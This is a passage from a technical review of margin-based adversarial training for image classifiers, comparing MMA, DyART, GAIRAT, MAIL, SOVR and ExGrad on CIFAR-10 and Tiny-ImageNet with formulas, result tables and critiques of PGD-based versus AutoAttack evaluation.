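The two main training methods based on the margin gradient are Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, and Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), by Xu and colleagues. Both search for a boundary point close to each correctly classified image and change the weights to raise φ there, which pushes the boundary away from the image. DyART uses the full margin gradient, while MMA uses only its direction for each image. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, DyART's robust accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, but training takes about twice as long. MMA roughly matched adversarial training in its first tests but did much worse in later ones.

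### How MMA works

MMA's objective has one part for correctly classified images and one for the rest:

minimise [ sum over correct images of max(0, d_max − R) ] + b · [ sum over misclassified images of the classification loss ]

The threshold d_max is a distance such as 32/255, and b is a constant that balances the two parts. An image whose margin is smaller than d_max adds the difference to the objective, while one with a larger margin adds nothing. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so the network first has to learn to classify it correctly.

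In practice, each batch goes through four steps:

1. Classify the images and separate the correct ones from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correct image, run AN-PGD, which takes a direction from PGD and finds the length by bisection. PGD's budget is the length found for the same image in the previous epoch.
3. Record the new length, and keep the boundary point if the length is below d_max.
4. Update the weights to reduce cross-entropy. Misclassified images count fully. Correct images count one third, and their boundary points count two thirds.

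Each image therefore has its own budget, which changes with its margin during training. If the margin is 3/255, MMA trains on a perturbation of about 3/255, whereas ordinary adversarial training would use 8/255. Ding and colleagues' theorem guarantees that lowering the worst-case loss enlarges the margin, but only when the budget equals the margin.

The one-third share for clean images was added later. Without it, φ became very flat around the images, which made it hard for PGD to find good boundary points to train on. Adding the clean loss raised robust accuracy by about one point on average over eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, but made no clear difference at 8/255. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 1.7 points, even though the term rewards clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues attribute this drop to a steeper φ, which makes the training attacks stronger and so shifts the emphasis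 of training toward robustness.

### The coefficient that MMA leaves out

MMA never computes the margin gradient itself. It lowers the cross-entropy at the boundary point, and cross-entropy depends on the soft logit margin Φ through ln(1 + e^(−Φ)). Its gradient with respect to the weights is

−∇θΦ / (1 + e^Φ)

AN-PGD stops where Φ is zero, so each boundary point contributes −½∇θΦ(x̂). The true gradient of the soft margin is ∇θΦ(x̂) divided by the slope ‖∇ₓΦ(x̂)‖_q. The factor of one half is harmless because it is the same for every image, but MMA also leaves out the slope, which varies between images.

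In a batch, ignoring the slope can even reverse the direction of the update. Suppose φ has a slope of 5 at one image's boundary point and 50 at another's, and an update would raise φ by 0.1 at the first and lower it by 0.2 at the second. The first margin would grow by 0.1/5 = 0.02 and the second would shrink by 0.2/50 = 0.004, so the average margin would rise. But MMA adds up the changes in φ, which total −0.1, and so would make the opposite update, reducing the average margin. Xu and colleagues criticize MMA in general terms for treating the coefficient as a constant and therefore not properly following the margin gradient.

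### MMA's results

Ding and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several thresholds, and trained the MMA networks with two random seeds. They ran 320 PGD attacks on each image, some generated against the network being tested and most against other networks. They also tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

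| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial training, budget 12/255 | 77.86% | 48.22% | 18.67% |
| MMA, threshold 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, threshold 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| MMA, threshold 32/255, second seed | 84.76% | 45.95% | 18.24% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

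At 8/255, MMA with the larger threshold is 0.7 points ahead of adversarial training with one seed and 0.5 points behind with the other, so there is no real difference. At 16/255, it leads by about six points with both seeds. Adversarial training with a budget of 12/255 can match MMA's accuracy at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is then about seven points lower than MMA's. MMA is also less sensitive to its threshold than adversarial training is to its budget. Raising the threshold from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers MMA's clean accuracy by about four points, whereas adversarial training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed.

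TRADES beats MMA by almost six points of robust accuracy at 8/255, with similar clean accuracy. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it under their own settings. Still, MMA catches up only at 16/255, where each method classifies fewer than one in five attacked images correctly.

The ℓ2 results are less favourable to MMA, even though its objective is to raise the average margin. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the shortest perturbations found by an attack had an average ℓ2 length of 1.03 for MMA with a threshold of 2 and 1.01 for adversarial training with a budget of 1. The two networks had almost the same clean accuracy (84.2% and 83.8%). Adversarial training with a budget of 2.5 had the largest average, 1.19, but a clean accuracy of only 65.2%. On MNIST in ℓ∞, adversarial training with a gradually growing budget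 did slightly better than MMA, and Ding and colleagues suggest that such an easy task doesn't require an individual budget for each image.

### How DyART works

DyART begins with a burn-in period of ten epochs of ordinary training, because only correctly classified images have margins. A learning rate of 0.1 worked for this period, but after a burn-in at 0.001, clean accuracy sometimes collapsed once margin training began, and the network failed to learn.

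After that, each batch goes through a search and an update. For every image with a positive Φ, the FAB attack takes 20 steps towards the soft boundary, the smoothed boundary that lies no farther away than the true one. DyART discards the points that fail its basic checks and then lowers the loss

(average cross-entropy on clean images) + (λ/n) · [ sum of h(R) over images with Φ > 0 ]

where n is the batch size, R is now the soft margin, and the cost function h is

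h(R) = e^(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The cutoff r₀ plays the same role as d_max in MMA. Once an image's soft margin passes r₀, its cost no longer has a gradient, and the image affects training only through the clean loss. Below the cutoff, the derivative of h is −e^(−αR), so a descent step moves the weights in the direction

e^(−αR) · ∇θΦ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓΦ(x̂)‖_q

summed over the images, plus the contribution of the clean loss. This includes the slope that MMA leaves out.

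For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues chose α = 3, r₀ = 16/255 and λ = 1000. Margins are small numbers on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which partly offsets the large λ. Even so, enlarging one image's margin by 1/255 lowers the loss as much as cutting its cross-entropy by 3.2 to 3.9, depending on the margin, while a ten-class network that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Enlarging margins therefore takes clear priority over clean accuracy when the two conflict.

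One weakness of using a soft boundary is that the soft margin can grow without the true boundary moving. Multiplying all the logits by a constant above 1 moves the soft boundary closer to the true one, just as raising the temperature β does. The soft margin can't exceed the true margin, and a large β leaves it little room to grow, but MMA's β of 1 leaves more room than DyART's β of 5.

### Why a convex cost favours small margins

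When training lowers the total cost, the boundary speeds s of the images (the rates at which their margins change) must satisfy

h′(R₁)·s₁ + h′(R₂)·s₂ + … < 0

The loss decreases with R, so every h′ is negative and increasing any margin lowers the loss. But the total loss can also fall while some margins shrink, provided that others grow enough. A convex loss is steepest at small margins, so reducing a small margin raises the loss more than reducing a large one by the same amount, which steers the optimiser away from shrinking small margins.

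How strong this preference is depends on α. The weight e^(−αR) for a vulnerable image with a margin of 2/255 and a safer one with a margin of 14/255 is:

| α | Weight at 2/255 | Weight at 14/255 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.848 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.939 | 0.645 | 1.46 |

With α = 0, taken as a limit, the cost is a straight line, and an update that adds 1/255 to one margin and takes 1/255 from the other leaves the total cost unchanged. With α = 3, the same trade lowers the cost only if the vulnerable image gains. However, an update that takes 0.8/255 from the vulnerable image's margin and adds 1/255 to the safer one's still lowers the cost. The setting that DyART uses on CIFAR-10 therefore gives images with small margins only slightly more weight, and h makes no image below the cutoff count more than 1.21 times as much as another.

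In experiments, the convex cost shifted protection towards small margins, as predicted, but the effect was small. With the same cutoff and λ, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% for the straight-line cost and 54.69% for the convex cost with α = 3. The straight-line cost did slightly better at larger budgets and slightly worse on clean images. With α = 8 and λ raised to 3000, the convex cost gave clean accuracy about one point higher than the straight-line cost, and robust accuracy at 16/255 one point lower. Convexity can't explain DyART's advantage over MMA, because the straight-line cost performs about as well and, below the cutoff, has the same gradient as MMA's stated objective.

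### DyART's results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained a larger 28-layer network with each method and tested it with AutoAttack. One method they compared against is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update.

The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate of the average margin, calculated from the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. The curve joins the measured accuracies with straight lines, and any margin above 16/255 counts as 16/255.

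| Training method | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average margin, capped (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% | 8.6 |
| AWP | 84.27% | 53.92% | 35.24% | 20.40% | 8.5 |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% | 7.3 |
| DyART, α = 3, cutoff 16/255 | 85.55% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% | 8.6 |
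| DyART, α = 0, cutoff 20/255 | 82.23% | 54.82% | 38.47% | 24.80% | 8.7 |

The main DyART network has almost the same clean accuracy as adversarial training and is more robust at every budget tested. TRADES is more robust than DyART at 12/255 and 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower. Its advantage at those budgets is partly due to the cutoff, since DyART stops enlarging a margin at 16/255. With a cutoff of 20/255 and a straight-line cost, DyART beats TRADES by 1.8 points at 12/255 and 3.2 points at 16/255, though its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. The cutoff thus determines the budgets at which robustness improves, and it matters more than the shape of the cost.

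The average margins differ much less than the robust accuracies at 16/255. By this estimate, both versions of DyART raise the average margin by only 3% to 4% over adversarial training. MMA, which was meant to maximise the average margin, has the smallest in the table.

MMA's 44.02% is nine points below adversarial training's result, although the two were level in Ding and colleagues' tests, which used PGD and a narrower network. The gap between MMA and DyART can't be attributed to the missing coefficient alone, because the methods also differ in their search, thresholds and how they start training.

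Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, is harder. Xu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on it and compared DyART with three other methods, including MART, a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Training method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.09% | 16.46% | 3.05% |
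| TRADES | 46.68% | 16.76% | 4.43% |
| MART | 45.51% | 17.79% | 5.31% |
| DyART | 49.71% | 18.02% | 5.65% |

DyART leads in every column. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 0.2 points higher than MART's, but its clean accuracy is four points higher. Compared with adversarial training, it gains about 1.6 points on both measures, so here it improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

### Do fewer vulnerable images lose margin?

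DyART was designed to stop updates from moving the boundary towards images that are already vulnerable. To test this, Xu and colleagues repeated their one-update experiment with DyART, using the same two partly trained networks and the same batch as for adversarial training. They measured the speed of the true boundary, not the soft one. On the network with standard training, 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255 lost margin under adversarial training, compared with 15.3% under DyART. On the partly robust network, a smaller share of images also lost margin under DyART than under adversarial training in each of the three lowest margin ranges.

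DyART also had the lower share throughout two complete training runs. The share fell over time with both methods but never reached zero, which is to be expected because the same weights classify every image and the clean loss also moves the boundary.

DyART halved the share, as it was designed to do, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only 1.5 points. The share in a single update only weakly predicts the final margins. The experiment also doesn't show that the convex cost function was responsible, because it didn't test DyART with a linear one.

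### The gains compared with noise and cost

Xu and colleagues give a spread of ±0.14 points for DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255, ±0.16 for adversarial training and ±0.19 for TRADES, but don't say how many runs these figures cover. For comparison, *ExGrad* trained each of its networks from three seeds, and its AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 have standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.48 points. DyART's lead of 1.5 points over adversarial training is well above that range, but its lead of 0.4 over TRADES is within it.

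Robust accuracy varies by a similar amount with the choice of settings. Xu and colleagues report twelve combinations of α, r₀ and λ on the main CIFAR-10 network, with robust accuracies from 53.50% to 54.82% at 8/255. All twelve beat adversarial training, but only six beat TRADES, so the advantage over TRADES at this budget depends on the settings.

The type of normalisation layer matters more than either. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over the whole batch during training and stored averages during testing, so the boundary DyART trains is not exactly the one attacked at test time. Group normalisation avoids this mismatch because it uses only the image itself. With group normalisation, DyART reached 50.03% at 8/255, TRADES 49.29% and adversarial training 46.27%. DyART's lead over adversarial training grew to 3.8 points, but all three methods did worse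 than with batch normalisation.

Training cost depends mainly on the number of search steps. For one update on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images with an 18-layer network, Xu and colleagues measured these times:

| Training method | Time per update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 ms |
| Adversarial training, 10 steps | 531 ms |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 573 ms |
| DyART, 10 steps | 743 ms |
| DyART, 20 steps | 1,171 ms |

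DyART uses 20 steps in its main results, which makes it take 2.2 times as long as adversarial training and 25 times as long as ordinary training. MMA's search should take less compute because it uses ten PGD steps and ten bisection steps, and a bisection step needs the network's output but no gradient.

For comparison, *ExGrad* found that AWP takes 1.19 times as much computing time as adversarial training. On a 34-layer network, AWP raised robust accuracy from 51.84% to 53.51%, a gain about as large as DyART's in a different experiment. In Xu and colleagues' own table, AWP gained only 0.7 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy. DyART therefore does better in the direct comparison, but a developer with a fixed amount of computing time could first try methods that need less of it.

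Extra training data helps far more than any of these changes to the objective. When Xu and colleagues added ten million images from a generative model, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89% and its clean accuracy from 85.55% to 93.69%. They didn't try ordinary adversarial training on the same images, so it is unclear how much of DyART's advantage would remain with that much data.

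### Larger datasets and vision-language models

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use margin gradients beyond small images. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) retested DyART, but again on CIFAR-10 and with VGG-16, a smaller and older design than the networks above. It reached 33.24% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 72.81% on clean images. They left out the weight averaging that Xu and colleagues had used and, because DyART takes so much computation, made their first selection of training settings after only three epochs of it. There is no adversarially trained VGG-16 for comparison, so the low score may reflect the network and the tuning as much as the method.

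*ExGrad* is the most similar recent method, but it measures each update's effect on the logit margin rather than on R. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at higher resolution than CIFAR-10, its best-known setting reached 45.36% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 44.81% for adversarial training. The standard deviations were 0.57 and 0.25 points, so the gain could be noise. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the same setting gained 3.1 points over adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark, it took 1.7 times as long per epoch as adversarial training.

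The computation these methods require is an obstacle on larger datasets, and other researchers have used margins to reduce it. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only part of each batch and is more likely to choose images whose logit margins are closer to zero. A similar filter might help DyART, which searches for a boundary point for every correctly classified image and then gives no weight to images beyond the cutoff. But the logit margin is an unreliable guide to an image's distance from the boundary, so such a filter would skip some vulnerable images.

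Work on vision-language models has mostly adapted ordinary adversarial training. This work often uses CLIP, which matches images with text and can classify images using any list of class names. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes the usual approach, which perturbs images to maximise the cross-entropy on a classification dataset, then updates the image encoder on the perturbed images. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reviews several variants, including one that keeps the model's outputs on perturbed images close to its outputs on clean ones. None of these variants follows a margin gradient.

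CLIP's margin is also hard to define because it depends on the list of classes, which users can change after training. Adversarial fine-tuning has a related problem. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that fine-tuning on a stand-in classification dataset departs too far from CLIP's original training and limits how well the robustness carries over to other tasks. A margin computed from the same fixed list of classes would probably have the same limitation.

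## Can a cheaper measure stand in for the distance?

DyART takes 2.2 times as long to train as ordinary adversarial training, mostly because it searches for a boundary point near each image. Researchers have therefore tried quantities that are quicker to compute, such as the first-order distance, the number of steps an attack needs, and the logit margin. Many of these methods do very well under PGD, but most of their gains disappear under AutoAttack. The remaining gains are at most a few points of robust accuracy, and a loss that adds almost no computation achieves about as much as DyART.

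### Training on the first-order distance

The first-order distance divides the logit margin by the slope of φ at the clean image, so it needs no search. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, built a loss on it. For each wrong class j they compute

r_j = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖_q

and add a penalty of max(0, d_max − r_j), where d_max is the distance they aim for. The image's loss is the sum or the largest of these penalties. For a correctly classified image this is the same kind of penalty as in MMA. If the image is misclassified, at least one r_j is negative, so the penalty exceeds d_max and pushes the image back across the boundary. The loss can also cover hidden layers, where r_j estimates how far a layer's output would have to move to change the label.

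The slope in the denominator is itself a derivative, which makes r hard to differentiate with respect to the weights. With two classes, and s for the slope,

∇θr = ∇θφ(x)/s − φ(x)·∇θs/s²

The second term needs mixed second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues leave it out by treating the slope as a constant when they update the weights, though they recompute it at every step. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy. Training this way took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues call the method inaccurate and computationally prohibitive, but the criticism about computation applies only to the full gradient.

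The remaining term, ∇θφ(x)/s, resembles the margin gradient but is evaluated at the clean image instead of the nearest boundary point. The difference matters even for the linear classifier φ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, whose first-order distance is exact. At the input (3, 4), the shortened gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) and the margin gradient is (0.12, 0.16, 0.2). Adding the shortened gradient to the parameters raises the margin from 4 to 4.20, while a step of the same length along the margin gradient raises it to 4.25.

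That is a small loss, but part of the shortened step only scales the parameters up, which doesn't move the boundary. Scaling also leaves r, and therefore the penalty, unchanged, so the next update pushes the logits up again. In a network, φ at the clean image may also be a poor guide to φ at the boundary.

Elsayed and colleagues tested robustness only with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On ImageNet, at a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 33% to 44%. Both figures are suspiciously high for a budget three times the one usually used on CIFAR-10, probably because the attack is weak. The average first-order distance on CIFAR-10 test images also rose by roughly 40%, but training optimizes that estimate directly, so the rise doesn't show that the true margins grew.

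### Penalising the slope

A related method penalises the slope of the training loss and leaves the logit margin to ordinary training. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, minimise the average of

L(x) + (λ/2)·‖∇ₓL(x)‖_q²

They justify the penalty with a bound that corrects the first-order distance. Let ω(ε) be the largest error that the linear approximation of φ can make within a distance ε. No perturbation of length up to ε can then change the label if

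(φ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓφ(x)‖_q ≥ ε

For φ(x) = 1 − x² at x = 0.1, the first-order distance is 4.95, but the true margin is 0.9. Here ω(ε) = ε², so the condition becomes (0.99 − ε²)/0.2 ≥ ε, which holds for ε up to 0.9, exactly the true margin. So a small slope helps only if φ is large and the slope doesn't change much nearby.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples, so in practice their bound is no longer a guarantee. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated upper bound on the error rate was 55.30% for perturbations of size 8/255, but their attacks raised it to 58.69%.

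Differentiating the penalty would again require second derivatives. They avoid this by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a short step away in the steepest direction, which takes two ordinary backward passes. It also makes the penalty sensitive to how the slope changes over that step. They tested the networks on 1,000 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
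|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Slope penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training, budget 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

The slope penalty clearly enlarges margins and takes less than half the time of adversarial training. But adversarial training with the smaller budget gives better results in all three accuracy columns. Finlay and Oberman put the robustness gap at about five points, which is right for the network trained with the smaller budget, but the one trained with the larger budget leads by almost 13 points at 8/255. The slope penalty is therefore a reasonable choice only when computing time is short.

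### Adding DyART's parts one at a time

Brooks and colleagues tested which parts of DyART matter. They began with a simplified large-margin loss, applied only at the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class, and changed one or two features at a time. They used a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each version they report two networks, one chosen for clean accuracy and one for accuracy under APGD-CE, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. The table shows the networks chosen for accuracy under APGD-CE, except for the ordinary baseline.

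| Training method | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With distances from FAB to the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
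| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The best version of the large-margin loss has about 16 points more robust accuracy than DyART under APGD-CE and 11 points more clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy falls to 0.13% under AutoAttack. APGD-CE therefore missed an adversarial example for about half of the test images. DyART's robust accuracy is only 0.28 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE. The repeated scaling of the logits could explain the large-margin loss's drop, because very large logits can stop an attack on cross-entropy without moving the boundary. Brooks and colleagues didn't measure the logits, so this is only a guess.

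The more accurate distances from FAB did not help, which makes sense because the penalty max(0, d_max − R) has the same slope for every image below the threshold. A better estimate of R changes which images are penalized, but the direction of the update depends on the gradient of R. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART's more accurate margin gradient explains its result under AutoAttack, and they recommend working on better gradients rather than better distances.

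This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin gradient. The versions with FAB appear to use the original penalty and a λ of 25, while DyART uses the exponential cost and a λ of 1000. The margin gradient also isn't enough to make a network robust, since the DyART network chosen for clean accuracy reached 84.89% accuracy on clean images but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

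Their conclusion that the exponential cost is very beneficial has weaker support. With λ = 25 it did slightly worse than the original penalty, and the large gain came only with λ = 1000. They never tried the original penalty with a λ that large. The gain also vanished under AutoAttack. The comparison used only one small network and one dataset, without repeated runs.

### Weighting images by how easily an attack succeeds

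Another approach keeps the usual PGD examples and uses a rough measure of the margin only to decide how much each image counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, so training should concentrate on images near the boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps κ that an image withstands, out of a maximum K, and weights its loss by

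w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K))]

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98, one that withstands seven has a weight of 0.02, and one that withstands all ten has a weight of about 0.00005. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch to average 1. Training starts with a burn-in period of equal weights.

In the first tests, on a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint. At the end of training, the PGD accuracies were 46.73% without GAIRAT and 53.76% with it.

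But the number of steps is a crude measure of distance. Zhang and colleagues treat κ times the step size as an approximate distance. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a perturbation can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. After that, PGD only moves around inside the allowed region, so further steps measure the length of the search rather than the distance to the boundary.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this failure. Fifty steps of PGD failed to change one image's label, so the image counted as very safe. But PGD had stalled at about the 14th step, and a version with momentum and an adjustable step size changed the label at the 15th.

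Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2, so it largely ignored most of the data. They also found that the fifth of the images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the fifth most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which tries to raise one wrong class above the true one. Weights based on PGD can therefore neglect images that are vulnerable to another attack.

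Wang and colleagues replace the step count with a probability margin, the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, usually measured at the attacked image. Their method, MAIL, sets the weight to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(a·(PM − b)))

where PM is the probability margin, and a and b are constants. PM varies continuously, and it depends on the attacked image but not on the path that PGD took to reach it. But it is still a measure of the network's output. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, PM is 0.46. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.76, although the boundary hasn't moved.

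Wang and colleagues ran each method five times on an 18-layer network, combining MAIL with adversarial training and with TRADES:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

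GAIRAT gains six points over adversarial training under PGD but loses more than eleven under AutoAttack. MAIL combined with adversarial training gains just as much under PGD, and that gain also disappears under AutoAttack. Only MAIL combined with TRADES keeps a gain, of 2.5 points, and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower. On a larger network, its gain over TRADES was 0.5 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

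The strength of the weighting may explain part of this. With adversarial training, Wang and colleagues set a = 10 and b = −0.5, so a confidently misclassified example counts about 150 times as much as one on the boundary. With TRADES, they set a = 2 and b = 0, so an example counts at most 7.4 times as much as another. The two versions also have different losses, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the strength of the weighting contributes.

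### Multiplying the logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) exposed GAIRAT's weakness with a simple change to PGD. While searching for a perturbation, they multiplied all the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. This doesn't change the network's predictions or its decision boundary, so it can affect only the attack.

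| Training method | PGD-20 accuracy, as originally reported | PGD-20 accuracy, logits times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The change made the attack much stronger against GAIRAT, but weaker than ordinary PGD against standard adversarial training. If the attacker uses whichever version works better on each network, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead to almost three behind. Running ordinary PGD for longer would not have revealed the problem, since 200 steps with a very small step size had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

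Hitaj and colleagues think that the larger logits restore a gradient that had become too weak. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so its strength matters only when it rounds to zero. A change in the gradient's direction seems a better explanation. With all logits multiplied by α,

cross-entropy = ln(1 + e^(−α·Φ(x; α)))

where Φ(x; α) is the soft logit margin at temperature α. For ten classes, Φ can be up to 2.20 below φ at a temperature of 1, but at most 0.22 below it at a temperature of 10. The attack therefore concentrates on the strongest rival and no longer tries to raise all the rivals together.

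In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, the cross-entropy was 0.97 for a perturbation that left the classification correct and 0.92 for one that caused an error. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes these values to 0.24 and 1.55, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy now selects the perturbation that causes an error.

This matters most when logit margins are small, as they are under GAIRAT. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, plotted the logit margins of attacked training images. Adversarial training produced two groups, one with margins near zero and one with large margins. GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA each produced a single group near zero. The weights in GAIRAT and MAIL had lowered φ on the easy images without raising it on the hard ones. In an adversarially trained network many logit margins are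 already large, and multiplying them by 10 makes the network so confident that the cross-entropy gradient shrinks.

The results under AutoAttack agree. Xu and colleagues report 38.16% accuracy for GAIRAT in their comparison with DyART. On 18-layer networks, Kanai and colleagues measured 37.7% for GAIRAT and 48.0% for adversarial training, and Gao and colleagues measured 32.57% and 48.57%. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed GAIRAT, had acknowledged that it does not withstand all attacks equally well.

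Gao and colleagues tried to repair the method by keeping any image from losing nearly all its weight. When an image's adversarial versions get low weights, the clean image gets the difference. This brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.60%, the same as adversarial training.

### The one-versus-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their one-versus-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

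ln(1 + e^(−z_y)) + sum over j ≠ y of ln(1 + e^(z_j))

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. The one-versus-rest loss also rewards a positive logit for the true class and negative logits for all the others. Kanai and colleagues compared the two in a simplified model in which gradient descent moves the logits of one image directly. After a long time t, with K classes and a weight w on the loss, the logit margins are approximately

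cross-entropy: φ ≈ ln(K·w·t)

one-versus-rest: φ ≈ 2·ln(w·t)

An image's logit margin grows with the logarithm of its weight, so multiplying its cross-entropy by 10 eventually adds only about 2.3 to the margin. With ten classes, w = 1 and t = 10,000, cross-entropy gives a logit margin of about 11.5 and the one-versus-rest loss gives about 18.4. Cross-entropy would need a weight about 1,000 times larger to match that. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured logit margin was 1.87 times as large with the one-versus-rest loss as with cross-entropy, close to the factor of two that the model predicts in the long run.

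A larger φ doesn't by itself mean a larger distance. Kanai and colleagues therefore also compared φ with the slopes of the logits at each image, much as the first-order distance does. They counted the images whose φ was too small, given those slopes, to rule out an error within the budget. Most of the weighting methods had more such images than adversarial training, while the new loss had fewer. Methods with more of these images tended to have lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The count is an estimate because the slopes come from single points.

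The full method, SOVR, applies the one-versus-rest loss only to the images in each batch with the smallest logit margins, 40% of them in the main setting, and keeps cross-entropy for the rest. Using the new loss on every image raised logit margins further but caused overfitting. Averaged over three runs, SOVR had these results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | AutoAttack, 18 layers | AutoAttack, 34 layers | Clean, 34 layers |
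|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 85.6% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 85.0% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 84.2% |
| SOVR with TRADES | 49.8% | 53.3% | 83.1% |

SOVR gains 1.2 to 1.4 points over adversarial training, nearly as much as DyART gained in its own tests, and adds negligible computing time because it uses the same attacked images. It also outperforms adversarial training when both use a million generated training images, reaching 60.9% compared with 59.3%. SOVR is therefore the strongest evidence here that a measure that takes less computation can replace the distance, although it uses the logit margin only to choose which images get a different loss. No experiment has compared it directly with DyART.

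### Measuring what an update does

*ExGrad*, from October 2026, uses the logit margin to choose each update. It takes separate trial steps along the clean gradient, the attacked gradient and the gradient with perturbed weights, each a tenth of the normal length, and measures how each one changes φ at the attacked images.

The method then looks for the best mixture. It assumes that the effects of the three steps add up, predicts φ for each attacked image, and divides it by the spread of that image's logits. This division cancels the effect of simply scaling the logits up. The chosen mixture maximises the average of

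ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) )

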